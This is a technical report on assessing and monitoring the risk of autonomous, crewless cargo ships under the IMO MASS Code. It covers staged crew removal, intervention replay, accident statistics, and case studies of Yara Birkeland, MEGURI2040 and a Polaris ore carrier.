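| People at risk | With crew | Without crew |
|---|---|---|
| The freighter's crew | 0.0040 | 0 |
| People on other vessels | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| Rescue and salvage workers | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
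| **Total** | **0.0051** | **0.0028** |

Total deaths fall by 45%, but deaths among people outside the ship rise to about two and a half times the original figure. This ship is therefore at least as safe as a conventional one if equivalence applies to total deaths, but not if it applies to each group separately.

The main provision on risk assessment in the IMO Code lists people on board, the environment and the safety of the autonomous ship, but not people on other ships. An owner who followed only that list could report that the risk to people had fallen to zero once nobody was on board. Under other parts of the Code, however, all ships should be able to coexist safely, system designers should minimise the threat to other ships, and a fallback response should avoid harming them. An assessment that leaves out other ships therefore does not satisfy the Code as a whole.

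The owner's best reply is that fewer people die. This is a serious argument, especially since seafaring is dangerous and seafarers' lives count as much as anyone's. But seafarers are trained and paid for work that exposes them to danger, while a fisherman gains nothing from the freighter's automation. The FSA limits are based on a similar distinction and are ten times stricter for passengers and the public than for crew.

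In the example, the two ships have the same weighted risk if a death outside the freighter counts about 2.4 times as much as a crew member's death. With a higher weight, the crewed ship is better. The tenfold difference in the FSA limits does not determine the weight, because IMO did not design those limits for weighing one group's deaths against another's. The administration has to choose the weight openly rather than present a single total that hides the choice.

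The risk to rescuers could rise or fall. An empty ship has no crew to lift off by helicopter, which removes some of the most dangerous rescue work. But a tug crew may still have to attach a line to it in a storm, and firefighters may have to board without anyone to guide them. If the owner is prepared to let an empty ship burn or sink, rescuers may be safer, but with more harm to the environment.

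Other seafarers lose a possible rescuer too. IMO wants a crewless ship to carry rescue equipment that works without a crew and to have a plan for helping people in distress. Such equipment may work for someone who can climb or hold on, but an unconscious person in cold water usually needs another person to get them out.

Lives saved should not automatically compensate for pollution. IMO's equivalence test lists environmental protection separately, which most naturally means that the ship must meet that standard as well. A cost-benefit analysis can express the effects on safety and the environment in money and add them up. Germany and IACS proposed counting avoided clean-up costs and avoided losses to fisheries and tourism among the benefits of preventing an accident.

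The people exposed to the added risk may also live in a country that did not approve the ship. IMO records that one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. Before the first voyage, an owner would do well to show the coastal authority the risk to each group, including any tugs or rescue services that the assessment relies on.

### National and class rules

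Many early autonomous vessels are small or stay in one country's waters, where national rules matter more than the Code. Norway's maritime authority set out a case-by-case process in a 2020 circular on unmanned and partly unmanned operation. It draws on the same IMO guidelines for alternative designs as the Code's approval process. The owner submits a concept of operations, hazard studies and an explanation of the safety philosophy, and a third party verifies the design.

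The United Kingdom has a more standardised route for small craft. The third edition of its Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, includes an annex for remotely operated unmanned vessels under 24 metres. Owners know in advance what a surveyor will check, which suits a fleet of similar survey boats. The UK assesses larger or more unusual ships individually, through a separate certification process for innovative technology.

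DNV introduced class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2025. They distinguish between functions such as navigation and engineering, degrees of automation, and control aboard or ashore, so a notation is more informative than the word "autonomous". A notation is evidence about the technical systems, but the flag administration still has to decide whether to accept the ship's overall risk.

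An assessor can use Japan's published risk analysis procedure, described earlier, to state how much the risk changes when the watchkeepers leave. Japan is also testing the arrangements in practice. IMO reports that the second stage of MEGURI 2040 uses four vessels and two remote operations centres to prepare the technology and regulation for commercial service.

For a new kind of cargo ship, the Norwegian approach is probably the safest of these starting points, because the hazard studies can reveal controls that no rule mentions. It also demands the most from the administration's staff. IMO notes that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee these ships, so a standard set of requirements may be more realistic for them.

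### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. IMO reports that several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target, and the road map allows the date to be revised later.

Before then, an "experience-building phase" is meant to show how well the voluntary Code works. In May 2026, the working group ran out of time to design this phase. The committee left that task to its next session, along with a reporting template, the specifications for a data repository and detailed requests to the sub-committees that will review the Code. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). In early December, five months after the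 Code took effect, there was therefore still no agreed template for reporting experience with it.

The phase will produce little direct evidence about rare accidents. If 20 ships operated under the Code for three years without a serious accident, the authorities could conclude from those 60 ship-years, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one serious accident per 20 ship-years. The reporting template should therefore also cover takeovers, missed objects, lost links and entries into fallback states, which happen often enough for their rates to be estimated.

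## Removing the crew in stages and checking the assessment in operation

After the flag administration approves the ship, the owner can remove the crew one role at a time while the assessor compares the assumptions in the assessment with what happens at sea. Removing the crew in stages is a safeguard only if the owner can also put people back.

### Five stages and the way back

In *shadow operation*, the software receives live sensor data and works out what it would do, but the crew control the ship. A cautious owner could go from there to a lightly supervised ship in four further steps:

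| Stage | Who controls the ship | Evidence needed before starting | Reasons to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Crew | Proof that the software cannot move the rudder or engine | It distracts the crew or disturbs their instruments |
| Full crew on standby | Software, with an officer watching | Miss rate in shadow operation, checked against an independent record | A miss that nobody can explain, or a major software update |
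| Reduced crew | Software, with fewer people aboard | Replays of every intervention, and drills without the person who is leaving | A recovery that needed the missing person, or a growing list of unrepaired faults |
| Remote supervision | Software, with an operator ashore watching one ship | Timed takeovers without help from aboard, and fallback states tested with the link cut | Responses slower than the time budget, or a link below its required quality |
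| Less supervision | Software, with an operator who waits for alerts or has several ships | A separate detector for failures that raise no alert, and tests with several ships calling at once | More alerts than planned, or requests that find the operator busy |

Shadow operation costs little because it can use ships already in service. *선박 자율운항 요소기술 시험을 위한 안전관리절차서 개발*, a Korean paper on safety procedures for sea trials, recommends fitting autonomous technology as a navigation aid on ships with a normal watch, as a way to shorten development. The method is good at finding objects the software has missed. It is much weaker at testing manoeuvres, because once the officer turns the ship, nobody can observe what the software's choice would have led to. A good officer also keeps the ship out of difficult situations, so the software may never be tested in those its own decisions would have caused.

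Each step should remove only one control. If an owner sends the engineer ashore and installs new lookout software in the same month, a rise in alerts could come from either change.

Putting a crew back on board requires cabins, a usable bridge and a relief crew with current skills, which are among the costs owners hope to save. *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland*, Aasen's article for the technology company Kongsberg, lists crew amenities among the possible savings and quotes a Kongsberg executive who favours delivering ships uncrewed from the start. Such a ship would have no crewed stage to return to. Even a ship with cabins may be days away from a relief crew when in mid-ocean, so the plan also needs an immediate measure, such as a lower speed or a second operator ashore.

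### What a standby crew hides

A standby crew is aboard to prevent accidents, and the accidents it prevents are missing from the results of the trial. In the earlier freighter example, the lookout software missed two ships a year, the officer failed to correct 5% of the misses, and the other ship failed to avoid a collision 10% of the time. Suppose the owner runs a trial of ten ship-years with the officer on standby:

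| | Expected number in ten ship-years |
|---|---|
| Misses by the software | 20 |
| Misses the officer corrects | 19 |
| Collisions during the trial | 0.1 |
| Collisions if no officer had been there | 2 |

The trial has a 90% chance of ending without a collision. An owner who then removed the officer because the trial had no collisions would be operating a ship that has a collision every five years on average.

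The missing information is in the 19 interventions, so the owner has to record every one and replay it as if nobody had acted. An analyst loads the recorded radar, camera and position data into a simulator, starts just before the officer stepped in, and leaves the software in control. Nobody knows what the other ship would have done, so the analyst simulates each encounter many times with different reactions and records the share that end in a collision. If the average share is one in ten, 1.9 collisions would be expected from the 19 encounters without intervention. Adding the 0.1 expected from the uncorrected miss gives the true figure of 2. If the crew records only half of its interventions, the estimate falls to about 1.05, which understates the risk by almost half.

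Some interventions are unnecessary. An officer may turn early out of habit when the software was about to turn anyway, and the replay will show few or no collisions. Counting interventions alone would therefore make the software look worse than it is.

Interventions that don't involve the helm are the hardest to record. For example, an officer may call another ship by radio or adjust the radar's clutter setting, or an engineer may tighten a leaking pipe in passing. Automatic logs will capture the radio call and perhaps the radar setting, but somebody has to ask the crew about the pipe repair at the end of the watch, or compare the spare parts used with the reported faults. A simulator can't replay the leak, so an engineer has to judge whether it would have caused an alarm, a shutdown or a fire without the repair.

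Developers who attend a trial are also a temporary control, since they can restart a frozen program or change a setting before anyone counts the problem as a failure. Conversation between ship and shore is another. During the Norwegian trial with three ships, bridge teams were still aboard, and WorkBoat365 quotes the technician ashore as saying "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". If so, the trial measured how well the technician and the crews supervised the ships together. Before the remaining crew leaves, the owner should repeat the trial and forbid the people aboard to help except in real danger.

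### How little an accident-free record proves

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* a year, the probability of having none in *n* ship-years is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

*r* = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show a rate below 0.01 a year, which is the freighter's collision rate with an officer on watch, the owner needs about 300 ship-years without a collision. That is 75 years for four ships, or three years for a hundred. A single accident raises the requirement:

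| Accidents observed | Upper 95% bound on the rate | Ship-years needed to show a rate below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 630 |

Safe fleets will also often fail this test. A fleet with a true rate of 0.005 accidents per ship-year, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of at least one accident in 300 ship-years, and so of failing at the first attempt. By contrast, a single freighter with the mediocre remote operator from the earlier example, at 0.04 collisions a year, has a 67% chance of sailing for ten years without a collision.

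Even those 300 ship-years have to come from the same system. If a supplier changes the software every three months, a fleet of 20 ships collects only five ship-years on each version. An assessor can sometimes argue that an update was too minor to matter, but the evidence for that comes from tests of the update, not from the accident record.

Years in service can also overstate operating experience. Yara, the fertiliser company that owns the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*, counted 175 voyages of about an hour each in the ship's first two years. That is roughly one week under way, or two if Yara counts a round trip as one voyage. Even if all 175 were free of accidents, they would support only the claim that the accident rate with a crew aboard is below about one in 58 voyages.

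### Near misses, interventions and simulation

An assessor can estimate the rate of more frequent events sooner. The 20 misses in the ten-year trial put the miss rate between about 1.2 and 3.1 a year with 95% confidence, while the collision record from the same trial provides almost no information. The assessor can combine this miss rate with the operator's failure probability from timed tests and the other ship's failure probability from traffic data, as in the layer calculation.

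Interventions are the best of these measures while a crew is aboard, but their number depends on the crew as well as the software. If the number halves in six months with no change to the software, the officers may have learned to trust the system, or they may have stopped watching closely. Independent sensors can help distinguish between these explanations because they record how many dangerous situations needed correction.

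Near misses still provide evidence after the crew has left. People are often reluctant to report their own, and Singapore launched confidential near-miss reporting for the maritime industry in August 2026, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026). On a crewless ship, nobody is aboard to file a report, so the owner has to find near misses from recorded passing distances. The ship's own target list is not enough, because it omits every boat the software failed to detect.

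Estimating accident rates from near misses is even riskier. If we assume that one in 100 near misses becomes an accident, 50 near misses a year would mean 0.5 accidents a year, but that ratio comes from crewed ships. The crew may have kept the other 99 from becoming accidents, so the ratio could change as soon as they leave.

Simulation can produce 10,000 dangerous encounters in a weekend, including some that no responsible owner would stage at sea. With so many runs, random error is tiny and nearly all the remaining error comes from the model. For example, a simulator that gives the software a perfect list of nearby vessels can never reproduce a failure to detect a fishing boat. The assessor can check for such gaps by using the simulator to predict how often officers will intervene on the next 50 voyages, then comparing the prediction with the actual number. If the simulator predicts two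 interventions and the officers make ten, it is not yet accurate enough to support removing any of the crew.

### Three programmes

#### *Yara Birkeland*

*Yara Birkeland* carries containers of fertiliser 11 nautical miles from Yara's factory in Porsgrunn, Norway, to the port of Brevik. The date for sailing without a crew has moved repeatedly. The plans below come from Yara, from Kongsberg, which developed the ship's technology, and from trade reports by Maritime Business World and Maritime Danmark (*Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*).

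| Plan as of | What the companies expected |
|---|---|
| The first announcement | Crewed from late 2018, remotely operated in 2019, autonomous from 2020 |
| Before a pause in 2020 | Autonomous by 2022 |
| 2021 | Two years of testing, then certification |
| Late 2023 | Autonomous within two years |
| Spring 2024 | Trial close to completion by early 2026 |

The pandemic caused the pause in 2020. The ship entered commercial service in spring 2022 and made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. In 2024 Yara attributed the further delay to robust technical solutions taking longer to develop than expected and to the lack of regulations for such a ship. Mooring was still manual then, and tests of the system that recognises other vessels had not begun.

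The crew of *Yara Birkeland* has shrunk role by role. Aasen reports that the ship started with five people and had three by the time of the article, with a third role about to move ashore. Yara says this is the electrician. On the *Dali*, the electrician restored power twice by closing breakers by hand, so an assessor would want to know how this would be done on *Yara Birkeland* with the electrician ashore. The short route helps, because Kongsberg's partner company Massterly can send engineers from its control centre, though not within four minutes.

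A separate programme covers moving the chief engineer's job ashore on *Yara Birkeland* and the two ASKO ships. In 2024 Kongsberg expected full approval by the end of that year. According to WorkBoat365, approval for one ship came in July 2025, an extension to two ships per operator followed in October, and the three-ship trial began in February 2026. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* reports that the three ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard. The next aim is approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. This order is sensible, since each step tests one role and a chief engineer's work already involves a lot of monitoring. However, the people who keep the lookout are still aboard six years after the date in the first plan.

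#### MEGURI2040

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched the MEGURI2040 project in February 2020, mainly because Japan's coastal shipping is running short of seafarers. Six ships made demonstration voyages between January and March 2022. NYK, a shipping group with a leading role in the project, said the second stage was aiming for full-scale commercialisation by 2025 (NYK, 2023).

The outcome was close to that date but more modest. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that all four ships in the second stage (a passenger ferry, two container ships and a vehicle-carrying cargo ship) had passed government inspection by 25 March 2026. Japan's transport ministry now hopes to create the conditions for full-fledged commercial navigation by around 2030. NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving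 Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) says the second stage was extended to September 2026 but gives no reason.

The ships still have crews. The Nippon Foundation compares their technology to "Level 4" in cars, meaning they can operate without human intervention in certain areas and conditions. But Riviera reports that the crew of the container ship *Genbu* monitor the system and can take control, and Kyodo News' *Passenger ferry in western Japan to run autonomously in world 1st* (2025) describes the ferry as operating "semi-autonomously". By early December 2026 the four ships had about three ship-years of commercial service combined. Even if they have had no accidents, that record supports only an accident rate below about one per ship-year when a standby crew is aboard.

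*自動運航システム等の検査の方法（案）*, the draft inspection method from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), also reduces human intervention in stages. It adds an inspection in operation to the usual checks of the design, equipment and installation. A ship that has passed only the usual checks is an "initial-stage" autonomous ship, and its crew perform every task planned for the software. After the ship passes the inspection in operation, the software may take over those tasks, and the ship may sail without its developers aboard. The ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* passed the initial-stage inspection in July 2025 and the inspection in operation that December, so it spent about five months at the initial stage.

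Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the project, told NYK that the Foundation's original challenge was a completely unmanned ship. Kuwahara considers this technically possible but hard to introduce, partly because of the rules it would need. The project's system leaves the bridge unmanned when conditions permit, but people stay aboard in case traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable.

Kuwahara also describes how crews might shrink on a coastal cargo ship of about 749 gross tons:

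| | Aboard now | Aboard under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation watchkeepers | 6 (two per watch) | 3 (one per watch) |
| Engineers | 2 | 1, with the chief engineer ashore |

This halves the number of people who could respond to a blackout. Kuwahara also suggests that, with support from the system and from shore, seafarers with an entry-level licence might eventually operate ships that now require a higher one. An assessor should treat that change as a separate stage. A less qualified officer may do just as well in normal operation, but the higher qualification matters most when the system and the shore support have failed.

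The Nippon Foundation's long-term goal is ambiguous. It has spoken of autonomous navigation for half of Japan's domestic shipping by 2040, but also of making half the coastal fleet crewless (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). The residual risk could be very different in the two cases, since a ship with an unmanned bridge can still have an engineer and people to fight a fire.

#### The Polaris ore carrier

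In June 2026 the Korean shipowner Polaris Shipping agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for one of its 325,000-deadweight-ton ore carriers. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a bridge that would be empty only under specific low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Polaris will analyse how its crews work, including how fast they respond. The navigation company Avikus will define the system, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify design changes, and ABS will review safety and compare the concept with current rules.

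This is a concept study, and the partners have not announced a date for an unmanned watch or a reduction in crew. The response times may be its most useful result, because Polaris wants to use operational data to set the boundary between human and automated operation. Times from today's ships will need adjusting, because an officer on the bridge now calls for help and explains the problem. On an unmanned bridge, an alarm would have to do both, possibly for someone who is asleep. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports Avikus's view that data and experience from real-world testing will inform the mandatory MASS Code. That gives the partners a good reason to publish the response times along with their conclusions.

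### How the MASS Code handles trials and change

A ship may start operating before its final approval. Section 5.5 of the Code's second part allows the flag administration to issue provisional certificates to the ship and its remote operations centre during the testing step. The administration can do so before the full-scale test if the individual systems have passed their own tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The certificates apply only for the period and area the administration specifies. IMO sets no minimum trial length in this section, so the owner has to justify in the test plan how much experience is enough.

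Section 6.4.3 calls for "further mitigation layers" during such tests, for example a different mode of operation from the final design. A standby crew is the obvious choice. These layers protect everyone near the ship, but they also cause the bias described above because they make the ship under test safer than the final ship. An administration should therefore require interventions to be recorded and replayed as a condition of the provisional certificate.

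In ordinary traffic, the officer should step in as early as good seamanship requires, even though waiting longer would reduce the bias. The freighter needs 2.5 minutes to manoeuvre clear, so an officer who waits until 4 minutes before a collision still has 1.5 minutes to spare and learns more about what the software would have done. But the people on the other ship have not agreed to take part in an experiment, so waiting like this is defensible only with a cooperating test vessel.

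Under section 6.4.2, if changes to the assumptions, systems or equipment after approval alter the concept of operations, the owner repeats the affected part of the risk assessment. If the freighter's remote operations centre took on a second ship, as in IMO's example, the owner would have to recalculate the chance that the operator is busy and repeat the timed tests with two ships.

Some changes also call for an additional survey:

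- software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability;
- changes to the concept of operations;
- repairs after serious failures;
- for the ship, any change to its list of remote operations centres.

If a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the administration that issued it reviews that ship's certificate and the other certificates it has issued to the same centre. The provision does not cover certificates from other flags. A centre with six ships under six flags could therefore lose its approval for one without the other five authorities knowing, unless the owner's agreement with the centre requires the centre to tell them.

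These rules apply mainly when somebody makes a deliberate change. If operators become slower or traffic becomes busier, nobody may ever edit the concept of operations. Annual surveys include operational records "as appropriate", but a year is a long interval between checks. Section 6.4.1 allows the administration to impose conditions for maintaining the agreed level of safety, and the administration could use this power to set limits on the measurements below.

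### Signs that the assessment no longer holds

| Sign | Assumption now in doubt | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts per ship | The operator's workload | Give each operator fewer ships |
| Slower responses | The time budget | Reduce speed or return to active supervision |
| Fewer interventions with the same software | That people are still watching | Run unannounced tests |
| A software update | The miss rate and most trial results | Replay old encounters on the new version, then run it in shadow |
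| A new route or season | Traffic, visibility, drift times and distance to tugs | Repeat the calculation for the new conditions |
| Longer lists of postponed repairs | That spare machinery works | Send engineers aboard before the next voyage |
| A tug or traffic service withdrawn | The credit for outside help | Remove the credit and recalculate |

The owner should set the limits before operation starts, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep a schedule. The limits also have to allow for chance. A freighter that averages two misses a year will have six or more in about 2% of years even if nothing is wrong. In a fleet of 20 such ships, there is a 28% chance that at least one will have six or more in any given year. Pooling the ships' counts is more informative. Ten ships should have about 20 misses a year between them, and 30 or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

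An owner can detect a problem much sooner from response times than from accidents. In the earlier time budget, slowing the average response from 2.5 to 3 minutes raised the operator's failure probability from about 5% to 20%. With a standard deviation of 0.6 minutes, nine timed responses give an 80% chance of detecting that slowdown at the usual 5% significance level. An owner could collect them in a few weeks of drills.

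Each new figure should be compared with the one in the approved assessment, because gradual changes are easy to miss from one report to the next. If alerts rise by 5% a quarter, after two years the operator is handling 48% more than the administration approved.
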